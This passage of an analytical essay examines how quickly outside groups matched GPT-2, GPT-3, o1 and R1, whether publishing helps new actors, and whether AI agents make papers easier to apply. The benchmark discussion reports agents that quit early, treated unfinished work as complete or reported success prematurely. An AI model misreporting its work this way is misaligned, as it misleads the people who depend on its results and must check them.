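He also asked when people would have expected a training run as large as GPT-3's, and combined three answers. The long-run trend in training computation pointed to a date about 25 months after GPT-3 appeared. But the largest models often used ten times as much computation as the trend predicted, and allowing for this cut the figure to 2 months. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory suggested about a year. Cottier gave these answers weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent:

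0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The inputs are so far apart that the result depends mostly on the weights, which he chose by judgment. The six-month figure is also a judgment, so we can conclude from the two numbers only that the lead was probably between one and 18 months.

### Attempts to match o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering and was much better at mathematics than earlier models. OpenAI didn't publish the training method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, so outsiders knew little more than that such a model was possible.

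Attempts to reproduce o1 began at once. By December, *o1-Coder* (2024), an attempt to reproduce o1 for programming, listed 15 related projects. Six were releases from companies or large laboratories, including Alibaba's QwQ and an early version of DeepSeek's R1. The list doesn't compare the projects' results with o1's.

A group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University published its progress as it went. It first guessed that o1's method involved searching through many possible lines of reasoning and then training a model on the whole search, including the wrong turns. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, then tried something easier. They sent problems to OpenAI's models and used tens of thousands of the answers to train Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open model from Alibaba. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with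 12 for the preview version of o1 and 21 for the smaller o1-mini.

A difference of one problem is too small to mean much, and Huang and colleagues' model still trailed o1-mini by a wide margin. They published the result partly as a warning, because they believed many laboratories were quietly doing the same thing and presenting it as technical progress. If they were right, some apparent replications of o1 came from groups that had copied its answers without working out how OpenAI trained it.

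DeepSeek is the clearest public case of an outside group matching o1. It released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) describes their performance as comparable. DeepSeek had no published description of o1's method to work from, but it had its own strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, and experience with large-scale training. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, which leaves some doubt about how independent the work was.

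### Two ways to build on R1

DeepSeek published much more than OpenAI had. Its report explained the training method, and anyone could download R1 and several smaller models, but DeepSeek didn't release the training data or the full settings. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the replication projects that appeared over roughly the next 100 days. These projects fall into two groups.

Some projects used distillation, training another model on R1's checked answers to difficult problems. DeepSeek had made its smaller models this way. The table compares projects that started from versions of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

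| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own version | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | about 80,000 | 73.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3 |
| S1k-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 |

Light-R1 equaled DeepSeek's score with a tenth as many examples, and a thousand well-chosen examples were enough to score 57 percent. The projects reported these scores themselves, and most of the outside groups had an advantage over DeepSeek because they started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Only Light-R1 and one other project clearly reported removing test problems from their training data.

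Other projects rebuilt R1's reinforcement learning method, which is harder. The ByteDance team, which also started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, struggled to get from 30 to 50 percent on the same competition. At this size, imitating R1's answers gave a much better result than repeating its training method, and it took less skill. DeepSeek likewise got 73 percent from imitation and 47 percent from reinforcement learning.

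Zhang and colleagues compare 15 models that groups outside DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. Some came from large Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, and others came from small projects. TinyZero and Mini-R1 used models with only 3 billion parameters, and Logic-RL used about 5,000 training problems. A small group could therefore try the method, though on models much weaker than R1.

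All of these groups except Xiaomi began with a model that someone else had paid to train. Ten of the 15 started directly from Qwen models. At least three started from DeepSeek's small models, which had already been trained on R1's answers, so those groups' scores are partly due to imitation. The largest model among the 15 had 32 billion parameters. None of the groups repeated R1's training at full size, although DeepSeek's base model was free to download.

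Meta had far more money and computing power than most of these groups, yet it took 15 months after R1 to release its own reasoning model. But it was trying to build a competitive product, which takes much more than showing that a method works on a small model.

### Comparing the cases

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2019 | May 2020 | September 2024 | January 2025 |
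| What outsiders got | Paper, small model | Paper, paid access | Paid access | Report, weights |
| What the developer kept | Full model, data, training code | Weights, training software | Method, most of the reasoning text | Data, some settings |
| Earliest known match | More than five groups within 6 months | DeepMind after 7 months | DeepSeek after 4 months | Smaller models within about 100 days |

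How much the developer disclosed doesn't explain how quickly the first competitor caught up. DeepSeek matched o1, whose method OpenAI kept secret, faster than DeepMind surpassed GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a long paper. DeepMind and DeepSeek both had strong teams and their own computing power, and could work out what OpenAI hadn't published.

Disclosure seems to have mattered more for everyone else. The Brown students needed Grover's code, and the small R1 projects needed both DeepSeek's description and an open model to apply it to. Published details weren't enough for these groups when a single training run cost millions of dollars, as with GPT-3, so they had to wait for a richer organization to release model weights.

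These are only four announcements, and the conditions differed between them. By 2025, many more people had relevant experience than in 2020, free software was better and open models were much better, so the shorter delays after o1 and R1 can't be attributed to any one cause. The standard of success also changed. The Brown students compared how well the models predicted text, Cottier required benchmark scores within 2 percent, and the R1 projects relied heavily on a competition with 30 problems, each worth more than 3 percentage points.

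The cases are also unusually famous. Many groups wanted to copy these models, and companies donated computing to help them, which is unlikely to happen for an ordinary paper. All four are language models that share a basic design and run on similar chips, so a team that had built one already knew much of what it needed for the next. A laboratory trying to reproduce a robotics result would also need the robots. Groups that tried and gave up rarely announced it, so Leahy's published account of how he made his weak model is useful evidence.

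## Does a published result mostly reach actors who could have produced it?

DeepSeek matched o1 without a description of OpenAI's training method, so a published description might only have saved it time. Most organizations couldn't have matched o1 even with a full description. The redundancy argument is that if nearly every organization is in one of these two positions, publishing a result has little effect on who ends up with it.

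### The case for redundancy

Cohen and Levinthal distinguished learning (assimilating existing knowledge) from problem solving (creating new knowledge), but they saw little reason to think that people develop the two abilities differently. They cited Herbert Simon and two colleagues, who argued that learning and creative work have the same preconditions and similar processes. On this view, an engineer who knows enough to rebuild R1's method from DeepSeek's report would also know most of what DeepSeek's researchers knew just before they found it.

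History seems to support the argument. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) pointed out that scientists have independently made the same discovery in thousands of cases, sometimes almost simultaneously. This suggests that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers work on the problem. Two years earlier, he had proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). If so, someone else would eventually have made even the discoveries that only one person made.

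The leading machine learning laboratories use similar model designs and the same benchmarks, and they hire one another's staff. More than five groups rebuilt GPT-2 within six months. So the organizations that can use a new result immediately may be the ones that would soon have found it themselves, and the rest may get nothing from reading it.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Testing the argument requires asking separately whether an actor can use a result and whether it would have had the result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked both questions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* to judge whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it, but the questions apply to any reader.

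Shevlane and Dafoe call it counterfactual possession when an actor would get the knowledge even without publication. The actor might discover it, hear it from others with similar aims, or read it when a different group publishes it. They think researchers should ignore the last possibility when deciding whether to publish. If every laboratory expects a rival to publish soon, they may all publish something that none of them wanted published. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. But anyone predicting who gains from a particular paper still has to consider that a rival might publish the same result.

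Whether an actor can use the result depends on what Shevlane and Dafoe call its absorption and application capacity. The actor has to notice and understand the research, and may need much more than the paper to apply it. In security research, it also matters whether knowledge meant for one purpose can serve another. For example, someone who learns how a system detects machine-written text may be able to write text that escapes it. This concept is close to Cohen and Levinthal's absorptive capacity, but Shevlane and Dafoe pay more attention to what researchers disclose and how they present it.

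A published result most helps organizations that can apply it but couldn't have discovered it themselves. It does little for the least capable organizations, which can't use it, or for the most capable, which would have found it anyway. The redundancy argument is, in effect, that few organizations fall between these two groups.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extreme cases in which many more actors can use a result than could have produced it. In the "Einstein" case, only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so even very capable readers gain from it. In the "script kiddie" case, the knowledge takes almost no skill to apply. A script kiddie attacks computers with programs that other people wrote, and with the right program even a beginner can exploit some software flaws.

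The zone's upper edge also depends on how long one waits. Merton thought that other scientists would eventually rediscover what a genius had found, but that it would take many of them to replace one genius. Without Einstein's papers, his contemporaries might eventually have reached the same results, but it could have taken them a long time.

A single release can help different groups in different ways. Suppose a university publishes a better method for recognizing speech, along with its code and a trained model. The idea is most useful to a strong speech laboratory that had not quite thought of it. That laboratory could write the code itself from the paper, so the code is more useful to a less skilled team, such as the engineers at the transcription company. The trained model is most useful to an organization that can't pay for training, perhaps a small call center with one programmer.

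### Putting numbers on the Goldilocks zone

Shevlane and Dafoe drew the zone as a curve. A simple formula expresses much the same idea:

expected gain = A(1 − D)

- A is the chance that an actor can apply the result once it is public.
- D is the chance that an actor able to apply it would have obtained it anyway within some period, such as a year.

The table uses invented numbers for three groups. The last column is based on the assumption that a leading laboratory can do 1,000 times as much with the result as a small group can, and a middling organization 10 times as much.

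| | Number | A | D | Expected new users | New users if small groups' A is 0.001 | New users weighted by what they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | 10 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1,900 |
| Middling organizations | 200 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 108 | 108 | 1,080 |
| Small groups | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 500 | 10 | 500 |

The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for a middling organization, 0.19 for a leading laboratory, and 0.05 for a small group. Each middling organization therefore has the most to gain, but small groups are so numerous that they still account for 82 percent of the new users.

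If only one small group in a thousand can apply the result, instead of one in twenty, most of the new users are medium-sized organizations. It would be hard to tell which figure is closer to the truth, because small groups that try and fail rarely announce it. So the total number of beneficiaries may depend mainly on the share of small groups that can apply the result, which is the quantity researchers know least about.

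Weighting the actors by what they can do reverses the order given by the unweighted count, putting the leading laboratories first even though most of them would have found the result themselves. The unweighted count is more useful to a government that wants many people to take part in AI research, while the weighted count is better for judging how much a paper speeds up the most advanced work.

In the original example, about 630 actors use the result, and only about 20 of them would have had it anyway. Even if small groups' A is 0.001, about 86 percent of users would not have had the result without publication. In that case, D for the middling organizations would have to be above 0.52, instead of 0.1, for most users to have had it anyway. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether middling organizations that are good enough to use a result would probably have found it themselves.

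The formula treats each actor separately, which is a serious simplification. If ten leading laboratories each have a good chance of finding the result, at least one other laboratory almost certainly will. The effect on everyone else depends on whether that laboratory publishes. If it has an even chance of publishing within the year, the expected gain from the first paper falls by half for every group. As laboratories keep more of their work secret, the chance of a second publication falls, and each paper that does appear makes more difference.

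### Using a result can be much easier than finding it

The psychology research Cohen and Levinthal cite shows that learning and discovery draw on similar abilities, but not that they require the same amount of ability. One of their examples is that students who have mastered algebra find calculus easier to learn. Algebra also helped Newton and Leibniz invent calculus, but millions of students who could not have invented calculus have since learned it.

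In structural biology, results are much harder to produce than to use. To work out a protein's three-dimensional shape, scientists usually have to grow the protein into crystals and fire X-rays at them, which can take months or years. Once one team has published a structure, others can use it as a starting point for similar proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, report that the field's results are easy to imitate and very useful to competitors, which is one reason the field is so secretive.

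Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not finished the work when a competitor published. These teams were more likely to build on the competitor's structure than teams that learned of it after finishing. They also took 1.4 years longer between collecting their data and submitting a structure, though some of that difference may arise because slower teams are more likely to still be working when a competitor publishes. They tended to add further structures and say more about what the protein does. Many of them could presumably have solved the protein without help, but the competitor's paper was still useful because it showed them what they no longer needed to do. The formula leaves out this benefit, since it counts only whether an actor gets the result.

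Some machine learning results are also much easier to use than to discover. Anyone can copy the ByteDance team's higher clipping limit in a minute, but finding out that it helped took skilled people and many hours of computing. The difference in effort is smaller when a paper omits important details, or when using the result requires a training run that costs millions of dollars.

### Being able to find something is different from looking for it

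Hill and Stein's data also show how often two teams finish the same project independently. Structural biologists upload their results to the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the results stay hidden until the paper comes out. If a second team uploads results for the same or a very similar protein before the first team's are public, it can't have copied them. Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent.

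Other estimates are lower. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several, including a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom. About 63 percent said that another researcher had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said this had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5 percent. For patents, Clancy divides the number of official disputes over who invented something first by the number of successful applications and gets 0.02 percent.

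These rates leave out people who would have found the result later, or who stopped when they heard that somebody else had. To estimate the chance of eventual rediscovery, Clancy supposes that the yearly chance p stays constant. The chance that somebody else finds the result within t years is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

At 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that anyone finds a missed result within 20 years is only 33 to 46 percent. Clancy doubts that the annual chance stays constant, since a missed idea may become easier to find as the field advances, or less likely to be found as researchers move on to other things. But if the estimate is roughly right, most ordinary papers would still have no replacement after 20 years, and the chance that a given organization finds the result is lower than the chance that anyone does.

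Merton's own account also supports a more cautious conclusion than "inevitable". Historians know which scientists made the same discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of groups working on a problem to avoid duplication, the remaining groups might not solve it within a given period. D therefore depends on how many capable people are working on the problem, as well as how many exist.

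More people look for results that seem important. In the model in *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), the most promising projects attract the most competitors. Papers on the proteins in the races Hill and Stein studied averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other projects. Clancy calculates that if an important idea had a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance of rediscovery within 20 years would be 88 percent. He concludes that ideas whose value is obvious in advance usually have several potential discoverers, while ideas that prove important only in retrospect may have none.

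This distinction fits language models. Once OpenAI had released o1, every laboratory knew what to aim for. Before GPT-3, Google apparently didn't know this, so it could probably have built such a model but was much less likely to do so soon.

Even first-rate experts can go decades without a result they could use. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked partly in isolation. In a 1990 newspaper interview that Clancy quotes, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Diaconis could use their results once he had access, but neither he nor his American colleagues had produced them.

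Cases like this may be less common for the most important ideas. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied what happened to American mathematics after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Clancy, they found little change in the total number of papers or citations to them, although American mathematicians began citing more Soviet work. He suggests that the most important ideas may have already crossed the border, or that mathematicians on both sides may have found them.

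Software flaws provide a more direct measure of D, because developers record when different people report the same one. Herr, Schneier and Morris found in *Taking Stock* that 12.57 percent of the Chrome browser flaws in their data had a second discoverer within 60 days. In a study of flaws that their owners were keeping secret, researchers at the think tank RAND found that others had discovered about 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years, according to CyberScoop. People who keep a flaw secret probably prefer ones that are hard to find, which could explain RAND's lower rate.

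The rates may now be higher because so many people search for bugs with AI. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that maybe a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program he works on, are reported more than once. He gives no time limit, so his estimate isn't directly comparable with the older ones. In the same discussion on the Openwall (2026) mailing list, another contributor described independent groups using language models to find the same flaw before the software's developers had announced it.

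Shevlane and Dafoe thought software flaws were usually easier to find than scientific discoveries. If so, D should be lower for most research papers than for flaws. The redundancy argument is therefore most convincing for a few leading laboratories pursuing a goal they all know about. For middling organizations, and for results that few people are looking for, the evidence is against it.

### Getting a result sooner

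Publication can give an organization a result earlier, even if the organization would eventually have found it anyway. In one of Hill and Stein's races, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University solved nearly identical structures of the same pair of proteins. The teams uploaded their structures a week apart in 2013, and the structures became public two months apart. Without the Irvine team, other scientists would have had to wait only those two extra months.

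Each of the leading laboratories in the example has an 80 percent chance of finding the result on its own within a year, if it can apply it. At a steady rate, that is a chance of about 12.5 percent a month. Three months after publication, about 6.4 of the ten laboratories would have the result only because it was published. The number falls to 4.2 after six months and 1.9 after a year. So a paper can give most of the leading laboratories a result they would otherwise lack for the first few months, but most of them would have found it themselves within a year.

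Cottier estimated, with wide uncertainty, that someone else would have arrived at GPT-3 and the research behind it about six months later. That is a short time for a university group studying how language models work, but a long time for a company trying to release a better model than its rivals.

A published result probably saves other scientists the least time where competition is strongest. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), scientists in the most competitive protein races submitted their structures two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, but their work was of significantly lower quality. Without the winner's paper, other scientists might therefore have had a result almost as soon, though not necessarily one as good.

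A second paper on the same result can also be useful. Merton noted that scientists sometimes overlook a published discovery until someone repeats it, and that repeated discoveries are more likely to be noticed. In Hill and Stein's races, the losing paper received about 44 percent of the pair's citations. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, its paper got 65 percent of the citations, but when the little-known laboratory won, its paper got only 46 percent. Citations measure credit more than use, and many readers cite both papers. Still, a result first published by an obscure group may not reach everyone who could apply it.

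### How intermediaries widen the audience

A person who can't understand a paper may still benefit from it if somebody turns it into a tool. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that a paper without code often prompts other people to do work that makes the method easier to apply. Cohen and Levinthal's gatekeepers explain outside research to their colleagues, and these intermediaries play a similar role for the public. But an intermediary who writes a program can also help people who wouldn't understand an explanation.

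Machine learning has many intermediaries. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists groups such as Hugging Face, EleutherAI, RedPajama and Stability AI, which build AI models and release them for anyone to use. Seger and colleagues expected that running and adapting such models would take less and less expertise and computing. People who write software libraries do similar work, as do engineers who publish simple versions of complicated training code.

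Intermediaries could explain how A for the small groups rises from 0.001 to 0.05. Suppose only one small group in a thousand can use a paper when it appears. A year later, somebody has released a program that does most of the work of applying the result, and one in twenty can use it. The expected number of users among the small groups rises from 10 to 500, even though none of the groups has learned more machine learning. A study that counted users soon after publication would miss nearly all of these users.

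One intermediary is enough to produce this effect. In the example, 120 of the middling organizations can apply the published result. If each has a 1 percent chance of turning it into an easy-to-use tool and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 70 percent. Without the paper, only about 12 of these organizations would have the result, and the chance that at least one would release a tool falls to about 11 percent. A paper that only specialists can read may therefore make a widely used program possible.

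Intermediaries can't remove every obstacle. A program can spare users the mathematics, but they still have to supply suitable data and sometimes expensive equipment. Users who rely on a finished tool may also be unable to fix it or adapt it to a problem its developers didn't foresee. They benefit from one result without much of the prior related knowledge they would need to use the next one. For some papers, no intermediary ever builds a tool, because too few people want one.

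### What this means for misuse

People who defend publishing risky research often say that dangerous actors could do the work themselves. For example, a government that runs disinformation campaigns might employ researchers who could build a text generator. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this is possible, but object to judging the risk by the most capable wrongdoers alone. Many others have less talent and computing power, and publication may make more difference to them.

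The answer also depends on what the researchers publish. Many wrongdoers might be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the research community could have had the original idea. Releasing the weights also helps people who could do neither. Seger and colleagues add that users can remove the safeguards from a released model and its developer can't take it back.

Defenders also gain from publication, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that defenders may already have the knowledge. A company such as Facebook employs many AI researchers and has good reason to look for ways people could abuse its services. If attackers are mostly less capable than defenders, D is higher for defenders, and a paper will give attackers more new knowledge than it gives defenders.

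However, defenders also differ in what they can do. A small online shop needs to recognize fake reviews as much as a large one does, but it is unlikely to discover how on its own. It may depend on a published method, or on an intermediary that turns the method into a product. An assessment that counts all attackers should therefore include all defenders too.

Defenders also need a remedy that works, and some can apply one faster than others. Bagnall mentions engineers whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades to OpenStack, a system for running cloud computers, while their own workstations update other programs automatically. An attacker who learns of a flaw from its published fix has much longer to exploit it on a system like OpenStack. Some weaknesses are even harder to fix. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and society can't easily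 stop people from trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of publishing research, which could still outweigh the harm.

*AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 software flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Attackers often lack a reason to use flaws they could exploit, so A should include motive as well as skill if the formula is to predict harm.

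Joos also reports that about 23 percent of the flaws with confirmed attacks were first exploited on or before the day they were disclosed. At least some of the attackers evidently knew about the flaws before disclosure. But the date of the first attack doesn't show how many less capable attackers joined in after reading about a flaw, and publication would have affected them most.

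## Do AI systems lower the capacity needed to use a paper?

An engineer who turns a difficult paper into a simple program helps people who could not have written it themselves, but many papers never get such a program. An AI agent, a model that can run programs and work through a task with little supervision, might write one for any paper on request. The transcription company could then use a new training method without employing anyone who understands it.

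### A theory built for human readers

In *Minds and machines*, Pedota (2026) challenges researchers' assumption, held until recently, that only people do the learning when a firm absorbs knowledge. He mapped the literature on AI and knowledge in firms, then carried out 40 interviews with technical and managerial staff at eight Italian companies. All eight treat AI as a core asset, sell it to others and have fewer than 250 employees.

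He adds four elements to the theory. A firm's "data heritage" is all the data it has accumulated, such as the transcription company's millions of recorded calls. Firms add to it through "data absorption effort", which competes with ordinary research for money and staff. "Virtualization of tacit knowledge" means putting experienced employees' know-how into a model, so colleagues can use it even if nobody has written it down. "Cognitive duality" is a firm's ability to combine knowledge of AI with knowledge of its own field.

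In Cohen and Levinthal's account, expertise in speech recognition mainly helps a firm learn more about speech recognition. Pedota argues that data is less restrictive, because a model can find connections between fields that no employee would have thought to compare. But he thinks firms still need prior related knowledge, because somebody has to explain what the business needs, notice when an answer looks wrong, and realize when conditions have changed enough that the model needs retraining. One head of innovation said that in ten years they had never seen a deep learning specialist understand a business problem well enough to produce a disruptive innovation.

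The interviews show how people who build and sell AI believe it works. Pedota didn't measure whether their firms absorb more than other firms do, and many of his examples involve models that a firm trains on its own data, for purposes such as credit scoring. A language model used to read papers is different because its developer has already trained it on a lot of published research. A company that subscribes to one buys access to prior related knowledge that somebody else paid to build. It can't buy knowledge of its own business this way, which is also why Cohen and Levinthal doubted that firms could hire the capacity they lacked.

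### Can an agent rebuild a paper?

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested assimilation and application together. The researchers gave AI agents 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference and told them to reproduce the results from scratch, without looking at the authors' code. They then ran each agent's program on a fresh machine to catch any results the agent had typed in rather than computed. A language model graded the attempts because a human expert would have needed tens of hours per paper.

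With help from the papers' authors, the researchers broke the 20 papers into 8,316 specific requirements. Each requirement has a weight, and the score is the weighted share that the agent meets. Suppose writing the code and running it each have a weight of 1, and matching the published result has a weight of 2. An agent that does everything except match the result scores 50 percent. So the best average score in the main test, 21 percent, doesn't mean that the agent replicated a fifth of the papers.

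Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved that score. OpenAI's o1 managed 13 percent and often stopped early, either treating unfinished work as complete or meeting a problem it couldn't solve. It reached 24 percent when the researchers removed its ability to stop early and prompted it to work in small steps. It scored 43 percent when graded only on its code, so it could write much more of a method than it could get to work.

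Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. They collected three independent attempts at each paper and counted the best. On three papers, the best attempts averaged 41 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 27 percent for o1. o1 led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The humans could use AI assistants, so the result compares AI alone with experts who had access to AI.

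Both the agents and the humans had notes from the papers' authors that cleared up ambiguities. Readers rarely get such notes, and both groups would probably score lower with the paper alone. The models are also too old for their scores to show what agents can do now.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, the researchers set in advance one result to reproduce, a standard for success and a computing limit. The agents could use whatever each paper's authors had released.

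| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the experiments | 41% |
| Code, but no trained weights | Train the model | 27% |
| No code | Write the code | 15% |

These figures suggest that agents depend on disclosure much as people do. But each row covers different papers, and authors who release nothing may work on problems that are harder to reproduce. Raff, who didn't use authors' code, replicated 63.5 percent of the papers he tried, but those papers were at least eight years older and some described well-known algorithms. Each agent had only one try per paper, and some results may be impossible to reproduce.

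The failed attempts used an average of only 29 percent of their computing budget, so most didn't fail for lack of computing. Like o1, the agents quit or reported success too soon. An experienced engineer can correct this. The ByteDance team, for example, knew DeepSeek's score, so it kept working when its own first attempt fell short. A manager who doesn't know what a good result looks like may accept the agent's first one.

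### Agents that work for experts

OpenAI's researchers know what a good result looks like, and they now hand much of their work to agents. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update from OpenAI, estimates that agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

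Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent that involved launching one, and 25 percent that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The low rate for the last type is a problem for the transcription company, whose last step in applying a paper is to change the live system that serves its customers.

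Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its agents' improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Learning what to delegate is a skill. Checking the work also takes skill, since TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that tasks that look complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. A company without specialists would probably choose worse tasks and miss more mistakes, so it should expect agents to complete less than 46 percent of them.

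But agents already replace a lot of skilled help for people who can direct them. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

### Recognizing what is worth using

Somebody has to decide which paper is worth rebuilding before an agent can start. OpenAI's researchers seem to make most such decisions themselves. Between January and August 2026, they gave agents more work at every stage of research but still rarely gave them high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

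*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Human judgment was the only available standard, according to Anthropic, so the researchers looked for pairs on which people agreed, and found 92. They estimated that an experienced researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model picked it 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

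With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the best model may have done little better than random guessing. A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* also objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the human raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the best model did little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web.

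Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, got a very different result in October. They wrote eight research tasks, each with a fixed way of scoring answers, on subjects such as choosing training data. A human or a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI coder, the same one for everybody, carried them out. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one GPU. The researchers recruited 24 experts and took the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline. They then calculated

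compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score / computing the model needs to reach the same score

The multiplier is the time an expert needs divided by the time the model needs, so it is 2 if the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. One of its attempts cost $282, and an expert's cost $9,123, including salary. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final answers, regardless of how much computing they used, doubles about every 15 months.

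Both results can be true because a model in TASTE has to judge which problem is worth working on and gets no feedback on how its choice would have turned out. In TasteVal, the problem is already chosen and each experiment returns a score, so a model can recover from a bad guess. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is what one would expect if the model relies on feedback. TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, whereas TasteVal measures whether the idea worked.

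The models in TasteVal still had some weaknesses in how they ran experiments. The best human researchers first measured how much a result varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake random variation for a real gain.

Choosing a paper is more like TASTE, and tuning the paper's method on the company's own calls is more like TasteVal, provided the company can reliably score the results. But a company could avoid some of the choosing by having an agent try every paper. Suppose 2 of 40 new papers would help the transcription company. A 12-hour PaperBench attempt with o1 cost about $400, so trying all 40 at that price would cost about $16,000.

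If the agent can rebuild only 15 percent of papers, it will find an average of 0.3 of the two useful ones. When a paper doesn't help in the trial, the chance that it is useful falls only slightly, from 5 percent to 4.3 percent. An agent that could rebuild 90 percent would find an average of 1.8 of the two, and the chance that a rejected paper was useful would fall to 0.5 percent. Better implementation could therefore make up for poor judgment about which papers matter, at least for methods that a company can test quickly and cheaply.

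### What newcomers learn when they use AI

Few studies have looked at people or firms with little expertise. Li, Lv and Wang (2026) studied new employees at knowledge-intensive firms in Taiwan, treating absorptive capacity as an individual ability that changes over time. In their first study, they took daily measurements for ten days. Employees exposed to AI started with higher absorptive capacity than the others but then showed a worse trend, so their early advantage could eventually disappear.

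Li and colleagues' second study compared employees who chose to use AI, employees who had to use it, and a control group. Those who chose it did best, and they maintained their absorptive capacity better and later shared more knowledge with colleagues than those who had to use it. The researchers conclude that new employees need some freedom over how they use AI if they are to keep learning for themselves.

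Ten days is short, and learning a new job is different from learning to use research papers. Still, the pattern fits Harlow's finding that practice that stops before mastery of one kind of problem helps little with the next. An employee who leaves the practice to an agent may finish the first project sooner but be less able to judge the second.

How much this matters to a firm depends on who will read the next paper. AI makes lockout easier to escape. A locked-out firm can subscribe to the same model as a competitor that kept following the field, and the model's developer will have trained it on much of what the firm missed. But the firm may still not notice that the field has become valuable. Someone there would have to think to ask the model, and TASTE gives little reason to trust its answer.

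### Three predictions

AI may widen the range of organizations that can use a paper. If it does, experts and novices should get more similar results when they have the same agent. Economists could test this by giving identical agents and papers to firms with and without machine learning staff, then checking which firms got the methods working on their own data. PaperBench can't be used to test this because all its human participants were experts. If AI does widen the range, firms without specialists should also start using new methods soon after publication, without first hiring anyone who worked on them.

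AI may mostly help organizations that have the best models and the most computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. Pedota expects early access to AI and data to widen the gaps between firms, because a firm with more data gets more out of AI and becomes better at gathering more data.

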